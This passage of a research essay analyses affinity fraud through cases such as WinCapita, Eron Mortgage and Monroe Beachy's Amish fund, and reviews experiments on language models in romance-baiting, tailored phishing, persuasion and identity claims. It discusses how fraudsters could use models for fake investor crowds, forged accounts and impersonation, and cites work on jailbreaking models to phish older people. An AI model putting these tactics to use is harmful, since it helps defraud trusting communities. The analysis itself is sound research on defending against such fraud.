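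Age and sex also affected who recruited whom, but the pattern varied between schemes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) used police data on a Chinese Ponzi scheme to link investors to the people who had referred them. Women and older people were more likely to join through other women and older people, and those who did tended to end up in lower layers of the scheme and lose more money. In WinCapita, where four fifths of the investors were men, men were especially likely to join through other men. Women sponsored 19% of the women, about what chance would produce, but only 6% of the men.

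A fraudster can give an AI persona any age or sex, but these recruitment patterns don't show that a stranger of the right age and sex would be more persuasive. Friends tend to resemble each other, so the patterns may only reflect whom people know.

Recruitment may depend on the history between two people, even when the recruiter earns a commission. In the Indian state of West Bengal, over three million people lost about $2.5 billion in a cluster of Ponzi schemes between 2000 and 2013. Samanta (2025), in *Analysing motivations of Ponzi victims in West Bengal, India*, studied more than 350 people, including victims, agents and a comparison group. The victims were often related to the agent who collected their money or had known the agent for years. Samanta concludes that victims tended to "invest in the agent rather than through the agent."

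### What a language model could take over

Kailajärvi ran WinCapita almost alone. A few people helped with the website and practical matters, but the police concluded that only he knew the whole truth. He dealt with members mainly through the website and email, answering under invented staff names to make the club look like a large international company. He set up shell companies in Wyoming and then Panama to produce official-looking documents. He also built a web application that showed real currency prices alongside "signal markers", which he never properly explained.

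A language model could now do most of this work. It could answer members' questions under the names of many invented employees, write the club's news and, since current models write code well, build the website and the application.

The saving in labor would be small, however. Even if Kailajärvi worked full time for all four and a half years, or about 9,000 hours, he spent less than an hour on each member, and the average member paid in about €10,000. The larger effect would be that people who can't program could run such a scheme.

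Members did recruiting work that would have cost a fraudster far more to do without them. They chose whom to approach, vouched for the club, answered their friends' doubts and sometimes held information meetings, although only 11% of the interviewed investors had attended any club event. Sponsors also risked more of their own money than other members did, by an amount equal to 13% or 14% of their annual income. Kailajärvi paid no wages for any of this, so a language model could not have done it more cheaply. A model could help sponsors write better invitations or answer questions that they couldn't, which might raise the recruitment rate, but it could not increase the number of friends they had to invite.

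Nor would a model have reduced the €89 million in payouts, at least as long as real members had to see real money.

### Is persuasion the bottleneck?

In the WinCapita Ponzi scheme, members with the most contacts recruited the most people, and the typical recruit joined about when the sponsor could first show a profit. Both findings suggest that members' friendships and results limit how fast a scheme grows. Language models that make persuasion easier should speed up growth if persuasion is the limit, but the WinCapita evidence mostly suggests it isn't.

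Rantala had no record of the people who declined an invitation, so he couldn't tell whether the top recruiters asked more people or were better at convincing them. The police could have settled this by asking investors how many people had turned them down. If most people who heard about WinCapita said no, better persuasion could have recruited many more.

Fraudsters may also use AI to imitate early investors rather than the salesman, because a new Ponzi scheme has no satisfied customers. Only 8.4% of the investors in Rantala's sample joined WinCapita in its first 16 months, and he suggests that several generations of members may need to make money before such a scheme takes off. Fake investors could report profits from the first day and would never need to be paid.

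Scammers already use fake group members to deceive strangers. Check Point, a security company, investigated an investment scam that began in October 2025 with text messages inviting people to a WhatsApp group. The group had about 90 members, who reported profits in fluent Hebrew and never disagreed. Their phone numbers were unreachable and their profile pictures appeared nowhere else online. Some wrote to victims privately to encourage them. Check Point believes language models produced the personas and much of the conversation, because the messages were so alike in structure, timing and tone. The evidence for language models is indirect, and Check Point sells protection against such scams, but the fake crowd is well documented.

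The US SEC's *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams* describes a lawsuit against three supposed trading platforms and four investment "clubs". Members of the clubs' chats allegedly posted screenshots of winning trades. According to The Record, the SEC says those members were fictitious and the screenshots manipulated. The clubs ran from January 2024 to January 2025 and found their victims through social media advertisements.

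Experiments suggest that people follow artificial peers to some extent. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI that urged them to eat better. For some participants, a second AI joined as a fellow listener, objected at first and then came around. These participants changed their attitudes more than people who faced the persuader alone, especially if they had chatted with the second AI beforehand. Participants changed their attitudes less when the second AI stayed unconvinced. The program introduced the second AI as a "dialogue agent," so the effect didn't depend on presenting it as human. Agreeing to eat regular meals is much easier than handing over savings, so the effect may be weaker in fraud.

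The share of AIs in a group also affects how much they influence it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described the same abstract shape to one another over 40 rounds. When one participant in eight was an AI, the group agreed more strongly than an all-human group and adopted the humans' way of describing the shape. When a third or half were AIs, the group agreed less. The group settled firmly on the AIs' description only when AIs made up three quarters of it. The agents ran on a model much weaker than today's best, and an even weaker one had less influence, so a current model might need a smaller majority.

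In a chat group that the fraudster has built, every member except the victim can be fake. In a real congregation of 300 people, fake members would have to number 900 to outnumber the real ones three to one, and the real members would notice that they had never met any of them.

A close-knit group is more likely to be drawn in through one real member. She joins a chat full of invented investors, watches them appear to make money for weeks, and then recommends the investment to her friends in good faith. Her friends trust her because they have known her for years, so the fake crowd only has to convince her. The fraud could then spread much as WinCapita did, with members persuading one another. Investigators could find out how often this happens by asking victims of such chats whether they brought in anyone else, as the Finnish police asked WinCapita's investors.

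## Why these schemes go unchecked and unreported

A friend's recommendation both spreads an investment and replaces due diligence. A woman who hears about a fund from her cousin assumes he looked into it, and he may have assumed the same about whoever told him. After a few steps, hundreds of people can own an investment that nobody has examined, each reassured by how many others own it.

The best record of what such investors checked comes from the case of Eron Mortgage, a company in British Columbia. Between 1993 and 1997 it took about $240 million from roughly 2,800 people, supposedly to lend to property developers. Eron was not strictly an affinity fraud, because it advertised and held public seminars, but most investors heard about it through family or close friends. For *Eron Mortgage Study*, Boyd (2005) mailed questionnaires to 2,285 of the investors and received 559 usable responses.

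| Step taken before investing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read a prospectus about the property | 55% |
| Reviewed audited statements of the properties' value | 13% |
| Sought independent professional advice | 11% |
| Visited the properties | 7% |
| Checked with a regulator | 6% |
| Checked the founders' backgrounds | 2% |

Eron guaranteed returns of 18% to 24% a year when a one-year bank certificate paid about 6%, yet 62% of respondents thought the risk was low or nonexistent. Their three main reasons for believing in the company were that other investors were getting good returns, that many people had already joined, and that family or close friends were among them. Both founders had previously been bankrupt and had run several failed businesses. Many investors believed that someone official had checked for this kind of history. Only 3% knew that no regulator was responsible for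 checking the founders' qualifications.

### Why doubters keep quiet

A member who becomes suspicious has good reasons to say nothing. She could be falsely accusing a friend of theft, and even if she is right, her warning may start a rush of withdrawals that wipes out her neighbors' savings and her own. Her safest course is to ask for her money back and give an ordinary reason.

About one in five Eron investors tried to withdraw their money because they were worried, almost all of them in Eron's last three months, when payments were late and rumors had started. Only 4% tried to withdraw because they had reached their goal or their loan had ended. Investors who joined before 1996 kept adding money as the interest arrived and lost about $115,000 on average, compared with less than $50,000 for those who joined in 1997.

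Shame keeps victims quiet after the collapse. One Eron investor, whose family lost $250,000 in three months, told Boyd's team, "My kids don't even know how much we lost." If parents hide a loss like that from their children, many will hide it from the police too. Nobody knows how many affinity frauds go unreported, because frauds that victims settle or accept in private leave no record.

### Do close ties protect investors?

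Scholars disagree about whether investors are safer with people they know. Economic sociologists have mostly thought they are. Granovetter (1985) argued that economic life is embedded in social relations, and that people sensibly prefer to deal with those they have dealt with before. Their information about such a partner is detailed and easy to get, and a partner who wants the relationship to last has a reason to behave. Criminologists who study white-collar crime think fraudsters exploit the same ties, because people don't guard against their friends. Granovetter also wrote that trust creates opportunities to cheat, so the disagreement is mostly about when the danger outweighs the protection.

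The law in British Columbia was in line with the sociologists' view that personal ties protect investors. A private company raising money normally had to give buyers a memorandum containing audited accounts and a description of the risks, but not when it sold to a close relative, a close friend or a business acquaintance. Eron used a different exemption, for mortgages, which the province has since abolished. Still, Boyd doubted there was compelling evidence that a personal tie makes an investor safer, and suggested removing the exemption for friends and family.

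*Social Networks and Loss of Capital*, a 2004 study by Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner, examined people who had invested in an oil and gas company that turned fraudulent. Investors with ties to company insiders fared better than the rest, while those who relied on trust instead of checking lost more. The two results are compatible because a friend inside the company is a source of information, and people who trust without checking choose to go without any.

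Evidence from a Kenyan fraud points the other way. Chicago Booth describes research by Yenkey, who compared the client list of a broker named Nyaga with the list of people who later filed claims with Kenya's investor compensation fund. Clients from the broker's own tribe were more likely to have been cheated. The effect was stronger in places where people could be attacked for belonging to the wrong tribe, and so had most reason to stay close to their own. Yenkey could count only victims who filed claims, so if members of the broker's tribe were more reluctant to file, the true difference was larger than the one he measured.

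### When checking misleads

Rebecca Nash, Martin Bouchard and Aili Malm, who had worked on Boyd's survey, did further work on the Eron data in a 2018 paper, *Twisting Trust*. They found that investors who had done some due diligence put in more money and lost more than those who hadn't, because the documents they relied on were forged. One of Boyd's interviewees had followed the steps consumer guides recommend. He and his wife asked a lawyer and the Better Business Bureau, a private body that collects complaints about companies, and both thought Eron looked fine. The couple tried a single project, which paid out for about four months, and then put in "more and more." A third of respondents said they had received an offering memorandum, though Boyd found no evidence that Eron ever filed one with the regulator.

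Probability explains how a check can do harm. A clean document is evidence of honesty only to the extent that honest firms produce clean documents more often than frauds do. If h is the chance that an honest firm's papers look clean and f the chance that a fraud's do, then

odds of fraud after the check = odds of fraud before it × f/h.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a one in five chance that an offer is a fraud (odds of 0.25), and that honest firms' papers look clean 95% of the time. If only 20% of frauds can produce papers as good, seeing clean papers cuts the odds to about 0.05, and she can feel fairly safe. If 95% of frauds can, clean papers are no evidence either way, and the risk is still one in five. If she believes she is in the first situation but is in the second, her risk is four times what she thinks it is, and she is likely to invest more money.

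This also explains why the oil and gas study and the Eron study reached different results. A company that starts honestly and goes bad has real wells, real accounts and employees who know that something is wrong, so an investor who reads the accounts or has a friend in the office may learn the truth. In a business planned as a fraud, the founders made the documents to deceive anyone who asked to see them, and a friend on the inside either knows nothing or is lying. Eron only partly fits the second type, because it held some real mortgages, although the provincial securities commission found that it had raised more money against some of them than they were worth. Whatever the founders first intended, the investor's protection depends on whether anyone or anything within reach can reveal the truth.

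Wealth may account for part of the link between checking and larger losses, since people with more money to invest have more reason to check and more to lose. Boyd's wealthier respondents lost about three times as much as the rest. Respondents who called themselves highly knowledgeable lost at least 75% more than those who said they knew little, but they were also richer.

The larger problem is that everyone in the survey had invested. Suppose 200 people hear about Eron and half of them check. Of those who check, 80 discover the founders' bankruptcies and walk away, while 20 are satisfied and lose $60,000 each. The 100 who don't check all invest and lose $40,000 each. A survey of the victims would show that those who checked lost 50% more, even though the average loss among all who checked was $12,000, compared with $40,000 among those who didn't. The Eron study shows that a fraud can satisfy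 people who check, and that those people then invest heavily, but it can't show that checking is worse than not checking.

### The Amish and Monroe Beachy

Monroe Beachy, an Amish man in Sugarcreek, Ohio, hardly needed false documents. The SEC (2011) alleges in its complaint that his business, A&M Investments, raised at least $33 million from more than 2,600 people, the vast majority of them Amish, between 1986 and June 2010. Beachy told people who asked that he bought risk-free government securities, but he bought junk bonds, stocks and other risky investments. By the end, less than $18 million was left.

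Investors who gave Beachy a check or cash got only a handwritten receipt. He kept the books himself, gave out no financial statements and mailed monthly account statements with invented gains. For at least his last ten years in business, he could not have paid everyone back at once. The scheme went on so long that Amish parents recommended it to their children, who invested too. Until 2004 he was registered as a representative of an investment firm, H.D. Vest, so a cautious investor who looked him up might only have been reassured.

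Deason and colleagues found that affinity ties went with longer-lived schemes, and Beachy's lasted 24 years, nearly eight times the median in their study. It may have begun honestly. Metainspiration's *Broken Trust in God's Country* (2012), a blog post that reprints part of a newspaper article on the case, quotes his apology at length. He wrote that his investments had worked for years and that he should have asked the church for advice when some went bad, but "I kept this to myself." Prosecutors dated the fraud from 1990, four years later than the SEC did. On that account, A&M was a business that went wrong, like the oil and gas company, but knowing Beachy protected nobody. He worked alone, so no one else inside could warn a friend.

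He closed his office in June 2010 and filed for bankruptcy. A court-appointed trustee would have collected what remained and divided it among the creditors. His church counseled him to withdraw the filing, and he agreed. Amish creditors formed a committee to do the trustee's work instead, under what they called the Amish Alternative Plan. They told the court that scripture forbade them to settle money disputes before a judge and that "the public spectacle of bankruptcy pollutes Amish testimony to the outside world" (quoted in Steve Sather's Bankruptcy News, 2016). Letters of support came from 2,316 creditors.

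Many investors told the court that forgiving Beachy mattered more than recovering their money, according to a New York Times report cited by The Immanent Frame, a blog on religion and public life. Some of them wrote in a court filing, quoted in Amish America's *The Amish Investment Fund Bankruptcy*, that forgiving him was "not shielding or protecting a brother."

Under the plan, the church's committee would have decided which claims were valid. The trustee, the SEC and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog objected that there would be no judge to prevent mismanagement or unequal treatment. In March 2011 Judge Russ Kendig refused to dismiss the bankruptcy case. BJC, a Baptist group that campaigns for religious liberty, quotes his ruling that the Constitution's ban on an established religion forbids handing a court's powers to a religious body. The Amish leaders did not appeal, and wrote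 to the judge that they accepted his decision "as the will of Almighty God."

#### What a private settlement would have gained

The plan had one advantage over bankruptcy. Wealthier Amish investors wanted their money to go to those in greater need, and the committee could have arranged that. A bankruptcy court generally pays ordinary creditors in proportion to their claims, so a wealthy furniture maker and a widow who had invested her retirement savings would recover the same percentage of what they were owed.

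Its supporters also expected it to be cheaper and quicker. It might have been quicker, since some creditors were complaining of delay in early 2012, more than a year and a half after the filing. But even if the committee had worked for nothing, it could have saved investors only a few cents on the dollar. The remaining assets came to between 50 and 55 cents for each dollar owed, and the trustee hoped to return up to 50.

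A church committee might have recovered less than a bankruptcy trustee. Amish America reports that Beachy paid off a $2.4 million personal bank loan shortly before he filed for bankruptcy. American law lets a trustee reclaim some last-minute payments to favored creditors, which a church committee cannot do. If the trustee could have reclaimed the whole sum, it would have been worth about seven cents on every dollar owed.

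The plan would have been hardest on people outside the majority. About 6% of the creditors, some 160 people, weren't Amish, and the plan would have sent them to a religious committee even if they objected. At one meeting, supporters called for a standing vote instead of a secret ballot. A grandmother who opposed the plan stayed in her seat because she felt too intimidated to let her neighbors see her position. The 2,316 letters therefore probably overstate how many people freely preferred the plan, though nobody can tell by how much. The same pressure would discourage someone from voicing doubts about an investment.

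Settling privately also puts future investors at risk. In Beachy's case the authorities already knew, and a judge later sentenced him to six and a half years in prison, according to CBS News' *Ohio man sentenced in $17 million Amish fraud case*. But when a congregation settles before anyone calls the police, there is no indictment, court file or entry on a regulator's list of offenders. The fraudster can then move to another town, where an investor who looks him up will find no record of the fraud.

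However, publicity about a fraud protects only people who look for it. Beachy's case made the national news, but Amish and Mennonite investors have since lost money again. Amish America's *Amish & Mennonite Investors Lose Big Yet Again* reports that federal prosecutors have charged Daryl Heller, a Pennsylvania businessman, over an alleged Ponzi scheme involving cash machines that cost investors more than $400 million.

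### What cheaper forgeries change

A language model would have been of little use to Beachy, because he produced his monthly statements alone for 24 years and his investors asked for almost nothing else. Forged documents help a fraudster only if someone reads them. In Deason and colleagues' sample, 13% of the fraudsters had used falsely audited statements. That share may be low because good forgeries were difficult to make or because few victims wanted to see an audit. Making forgery easier would matter a great deal in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

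Forging documents has become much easier for fraudsters whose targets do ask for them. Convincing accounts used to require someone who understood accounting, because the figures must agree across pages and years and the notes must read as if an auditor wrote them. A current model can draft such accounts in minutes, build a professional website, and write references from invented clients.

In December 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using AI to write the text of fake investment websites and to make false identity documents, though it didn't say how often. The invented investors that Check Point found in an October 2025 chat group acted as references, since they were there to confirm that the investment paid. Both examples come mainly from online fraud by strangers, where victims have only documents and messages to judge by, whereas an insider's victims have known him for years and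 ask for less proof.

Forgery could still matter inside a community, because one member who checks the accounts can protect the many who don't. If 13% of investors look at the audited statements, as in Eron, about 20 would do so in a scheme with 150 investors, the median in Deason and colleagues' data. If each of the 20 has a 10% chance of spotting a crude forgery, the chance that at least one of them does is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). If a better forgery cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance that anyone spots it falls to 18%.

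The calculation assumes that readers judge independently and that anyone who notices a problem speaks up. The second assumption is doubtful in a community where a grandmother won't stand up to vote. The calculation also covers only documents that the fraudster supplies. A member who finds the auditor's phone number herself can still call and check whether an audit is real. In the INDXcoin case, Hacken's actual scores contradicted what Regalado had told buyers.

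Good forgeries would also hurt honest businesses. As f approaches h, an honest firm's audit reassures investors less, and they have to rely more on whom they know. That would help the insider, because their standing in the community is real.

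## What experiments show about language models and trust

A fraudster who belongs to a community has little need of a language model to win his neighbors' trust, but an outsider working online can now use one to hold the conversations he needs to win it. Researchers have tested how well models do this in romance-baiting, phishing (messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password), and persuasion about politics and charity. These experiments help answer whether people come to trust a model and whether tailoring is the reason. They don't test affinity fraud itself, because in none of them did a model pose as a member of a participant's own congregation or ethnic community, propose an investment, and leave the participant free to ask other members about it.

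### A week of chatting with a model

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) began by interviewing 145 insiders from romance-baiting scam compounds in Southeast Asia, along with five victims, between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

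Workers in these compounds first send opening messages in bulk and drop anyone who seems poor, skeptical or slow to reply. They spend the following weeks building trust with those who remain, then hand them to senior staff, who take the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff did outreach and trust-building. The paper's abstract applies that share to scam labor in general, but it comes from this one division.

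Outreach and trust-building would also be the easiest work for a model to take over, because workers do it in text and follow a playbook. From late 2024 the researchers asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they questioned said workers used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, translate, and draft replies based on the chat so far. Nobody described a model that ran the trust-building stage alone, and insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than the software.

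To find out whether a model could build trust on its own, the researchers recruited volunteers from around an Indian university and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both now well behind the best models. The partners had similar invented life stories, kept the conversation platonic and followed the same broad plan. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

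Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (about ten) installed the app the model recommended and 18% (about four) installed the one the human recommended. Participants also gave the model higher scores on questionnaires about trust (p = 0.007, so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, and too small to rule out chance for reliability (p = 0.076). Reliability presumably matters more to someone handing over savings, and long acquaintance in a community gives people evidence about it.

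The gap in app installations is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Every participant dealt with both partners, so the significance of the gap depends on how many people installed both apps. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if the four who installed the human's app were all among the ten who installed the model's, and p = 0.18 if none of them were. The apps also differed. The model recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, and some people may have had more use for the first.

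Participants sent the model 70% to 80% of their messages. One described its persona as "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say." The human partners fitted the chats into their working day, while the model could always give its full attention. Tailoring to a group can't explain the result, because the personas were a software engineer from Mumbai and a social media consultant from Delhi, and the participants came from 12 countries. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can win a stranger's affection by being attentive, but it wasn't designed to test whether a shared background would have helped.

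The experiment was also small and artificial. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Unlike real targets, the rest had instructions to keep chatting, and nobody asked them for money. Real scammers have months of practice, so the human partners were probably less skilled than those a model would compete with in a scam compound.

Most important for affinity fraud, the participants had no shared community in which to check the partner's story. A newcomer who befriends members of a congregation must expect them to talk to one another. If each of 50 members had only an independent 5% chance of mentioning him to someone who could tell that he didn't belong, the chance that none would is about 8% (0.95^50). After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, and they may be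 right, but it also suggests that the signs were there for anyone with a reason to look, and one suspicious member of a group can give the others that reason.

Software is unlikely to raise the alarm instead, because commercial content filters look for threats and abuse, and a patient, friendly conversation contains neither.

### Emails that fit the reader

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest phishing trial to compare tailored with untailored messages. It tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's regular security training. For employees who had left some trace online, a program gathered the public information and wrote a tailored email, at about three cents per person. Ten percent of those people clicked the link, compared with about 4% for generic emails, whether a person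 or a model had written them.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization almost triples the click rate, but everyone who received a personalized email had public information online, while most of the generic emails went to people who had none. Among people with public information, the generic AI-written email had a click rate of 5.6% to 7.6%, depending on how much information there was. Compared with that rate, personalization raised clicks by roughly half, though this comparison rests on about 300 people.

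More information about the recipients didn't make the emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, about half the rate of people with short or medium ones. In the study, the model repeated the facts when it had only a few, but paraphrased and strayed from them when it had many. This is bad news for close-knit communities, since a fraudster may need only a few facts, and the basic facts about a congregation are the same for every member.

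A senior phishing researcher who spent seven minutes on each email did much better than the model, getting 24 clicks from 99 delivered messages. That pace is far too slow for someone who wants to reach thousands of strangers, but the median Ponzi scheme in Deason and colleagues' sample had 150 investors, and writing to that many people would take seventeen and a half hours. A fraudster targeting a single congregation has time to write his own messages, so a model's speed would help him much less than it would help someone targeting many communities at once.

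The German trial used fairly small models that could run on one graphics processor, and better models may have closed the gap with human writers. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, split 101 people into four groups. Fully automated emails and emails by human experts each drew clicks from 54% of recipients, against 12% in the control group. AI emails written with human help drew clicks from only slightly more, 56%. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error around each figure is roughly 20 points. The AI emails clearly beat the control emails, but the experiment was too small to show that they worked as well as the experts' emails.

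The evidence on older adults is thinner. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. The emails were loosely tailored to a group, since they addressed older people in general rather than each recipient's circumstances. The researchers sent no human-written or untailored emails for comparison, so we can't tell what the tailoring added.

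| Share who clicked | Recipients | AI-written, tailored | Human-written, tailored | Generic or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff | 10.0% | 24.2% | 3.7% (AI), 4.1% (human) |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older adults | 11% (up to three emails each) | Not tested | Not tested |

The click rates aren't comparable between rows. The German staff, for instance, had received a warning about phishing a week before the emails began.

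### What a mutual acquaintance adds

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) compared emails tailored to a group with emails tailored to a person in a survey of 180 American workers, who knew that the emails were simulated. GPT-4o wrote each worker eight emails at four levels of detail. The lowest level used only the workplace, so the email would suit any colleague equally well. The second added the worker's name and job title. The third added their responsibilities, which tailored the email to the person, and the highest added a coworker's name and a project they shared.

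| Information the model had | How convincing (0–100) | Would click |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| + name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| + responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| + coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

When the model was given only the workplace, workers said they would click on nearly a third of the emails. Adding the worker's name, title and duties made no clear difference, but adding a coworker and a project did. In 300 of the 358 emails at the highest level of personalization, a named sender mentioned the coworker, and workers said they would click on 47% of these. By subtraction, the figure for the other 58 was only about 21%. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and the model chose the sender, so the difference may have other causes, though it fits the way endorsed schemes work.

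In a real workplace or congregation, people usually check an odd message with someone they know. A worker who gets one about a project with Taylor can ask Taylor. At every level of detail, about half of the survey participants who wouldn't click chose to "investigate further," but they had nobody to ask.

Tailoring also made people less likely to report messages they didn't fall for. Among responses other than clicking, reporting the email as phishing fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while simply deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. Members of close-knit groups already have reasons to keep quiet about suspected fraud, so if this pattern holds outside a survey, a well-tailored scam would produce even fewer warnings.

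In a separate rating study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers also rated more personalized emails as less suspicious. Across 35 AI-written emails, the rank correlation between personalization and suspicion was −0.49, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. However, readers can still ignore a message that seems normal to them.

### Arguments tailored to a group

Tailoring looks much weaker in experiments on political opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, then measured how far their agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Giving models personal information, such as the participant's existing opinion and reasons or their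 age and party, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

One tested instruction was moral reframing, which means recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own values. A fraudster does something similar when he presents an investment as God's plan. Models told to use moral reframing did worse than models given the plain instruction. The most effective instruction was to supply a lot of information, which moved people by 10.6 points, but models that made more claims also made more false ones. That would bother an honest campaigner but not a fraudster. It may matter most for investors who ask questions, since a model can answer each question with new, plausible figures.

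This result doesn't show that tailoring is useless in affinity fraud. First, the participants revealed a good deal about themselves during the conversation, so even a model with no advance information could adapt to them. That may be part of why conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Second, the experiment tailored only the argument. The models didn't claim to share anyone's party, faith or hometown, and affinity fraud depends mainly on such claims.

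Earlier research on tailored persuasion was already inconsistent. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of work on persuasion by AI, Jones and Bergen (2024) noted that some studies had found only a limited advantage in fitting messages to a person's demographic or psychological profile. Others, including one by Salvi and colleagues, found that people rated tailored AI messages as more persuasive than generic ones.

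The nearest thing to a test of tailoring messages to a group, with real money at stake, is a study of charity appeals. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, sorted Americans into 24 types by age, sex, politics and religiosity, then showed each person six short social media posts for cancer charities. Some posts addressed the reader's own type, some addressed nobody in particular, and some deliberately addressed the wrong type. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might read an appeal meant for young, secular, left-wing women. People wrote half the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or donate any part of it.

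The experiment ran twice, with 658 and 642 participants, and the model's posts raised slightly more than the human ones both times. Tailoring to the right type helped in the second run, and tailoring to the wrong type hurt in the first. So tailoring can help, but not reliably, and it can backfire when it gets a group wrong.

In the second experiment, the human writers were ordinary Americans who wrote the tailored posts for people of their own type, and the researchers paid them to raise as much as they could. The model still outperformed them overall. But a type such as older religious conservative men isn't a community. Its members mostly don't know one another, and a 280-character post about cancer research leaves little room for the vocabulary that would show whether the writer is really one of them. The stakes were also small, at ten cents.

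### Claiming to belong

People's willingness to go along with a claim can depend heavily on who seems to be making it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues in which people heard others give an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with it 32% of the time when group identity played no part, 58% when the others belonged to their own group, and 8% when the others belonged to an opposing group. These percentages can't be compared directly with Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion scores, which measure something different, but they suggest that the experiments on tailored arguments left out a powerful influence, the speaker's apparent group.

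*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a field test in which staff at a large university received emails made to look as if they came from inside the university. AI-written emails did about as well as human-written ones. Of the 684 people who received an AI-written email, 87 clicked the link and 35 then entered data. The results depended heavily on the story used. Subtracting the other categories from the totals shows that 46 of the 241 people whose email posed as a message from their supervisor clicked, compared with one of the 216 who received a common phishing message.

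A supervisor's name carries authority only inside the organization, so this trial comes closer than the other phishing trials to remote impersonation of a community's leader. But affinity fraud requires the recipient to believe more. Clicking a link from your boss takes a second and is part of the job. Putting $50,000 into a fund because your pastor seems to recommend it takes days at least, and you will probably see him on Sunday and can ask him about it.

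In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) had a language model pose as potential victims to learn how often real scammers claim common ground. They set up accounts for 37 fictional Americans on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky and waited for strangers to write. In seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scam accounts made contact, and the system talked with 568 of them. Another model marked which of nine trust-building tactics the scammer used in each of the longer conversations.

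"Common ground and identity claims" were marked in 78.5% of conversations. The definition covers claims to share an employer, school, nationality or faith, as well as insider language, which sounds much like affinity fraud. But in the paper's example, a scammer complains about unwanted sales messages on Bluesky and asks whether the victim has had the same experience. If complaints like that count, 78.5% is better read as an upper limit on how often scammers claimed to belong to the victim's religion or community, and the true figure could be far lower.

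The same classifier marked social proof, which includes mentions of mutual acquaintances, in only 2.3% of conversations. These scammers approached strangers, so they had no mutual acquaintances to mention, whereas a real member of a congregation can mention dozens.

### Whether members would notice

An outsider who writes to a community has to get the details and the tone right. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, a third of the comments about personal details were about ones that made a message less believable. One message told a participant to bring her lesson plans, though her job involved none. Tone hurt slightly more often than it helped. One worker found an email convincing because it was casual, as messages in that office usually are, while another rejected one as "way too white collar for the people I am interacting with." Participants also noticed when an email made a request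 that would normally have come by phone or workplace chat, and 58 of the 62 comments about the channel were negative. A model can learn from published text how Baptists or Orthodox Jews generally write, but it can learn much less about whether a particular congregation announces things by email or by phone.

The participants were office workers who knew they were reading simulated phishing, which presumably made them more alert. They were judging GPT-4o, and a current model would make fewer mistakes of tone. Its factual mistakes depend less on the model's quality than on whether anyone has written the facts down.

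Human scammers make mistakes of this kind too. Spokoyny and colleagues describe a scammer who chatted about Baltimore Ravens games as an example of a high degree of personalization. The invented victim was from Baltimore and interested in baseball, but the Ravens play football.

It is harder to tell from these experiments whether a model can pass as a native speaker of a community's language. Most of them used English, and none tested whether native speakers of a minority language or dialect could tell a model's writing from a native speaker's. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that ChatGPT let workers write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, and the paper describes the result as native-level. These languages all have many millions of speakers and plenty of text for a model to learn from. A small community's language may have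 very little text, and its religious idiom may exist mostly in speech.

Spokoyny and colleagues found that some Nigerian scammers test for membership in ordinary conversation, using the code word "alaye" early in a chat so that fellow scammers will recognize it and neither side wastes time. The model, playing an American, said it didn't know the word and asked what it meant. This reply fit the part, and the scammer could take it as a sign that the victim was real. If the model had been playing a fellow Nigerian, not knowing the word would have exposed it. Later models may know the word now that researchers have published it.

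## How AI is already used against communities

Outside experiments, the best-documented use of AI against religious communities is the impersonation of clergy. Scammers use a preacher's recorded sermons to make a deepfake (a synthetic video or voice recording of a real person), then use it to ask followers for money. Affinity fraud in the strict sense involves an investment, whereas these scammers mostly ask for gifts and fees, but they exploit the same trust.

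### Faked clergy

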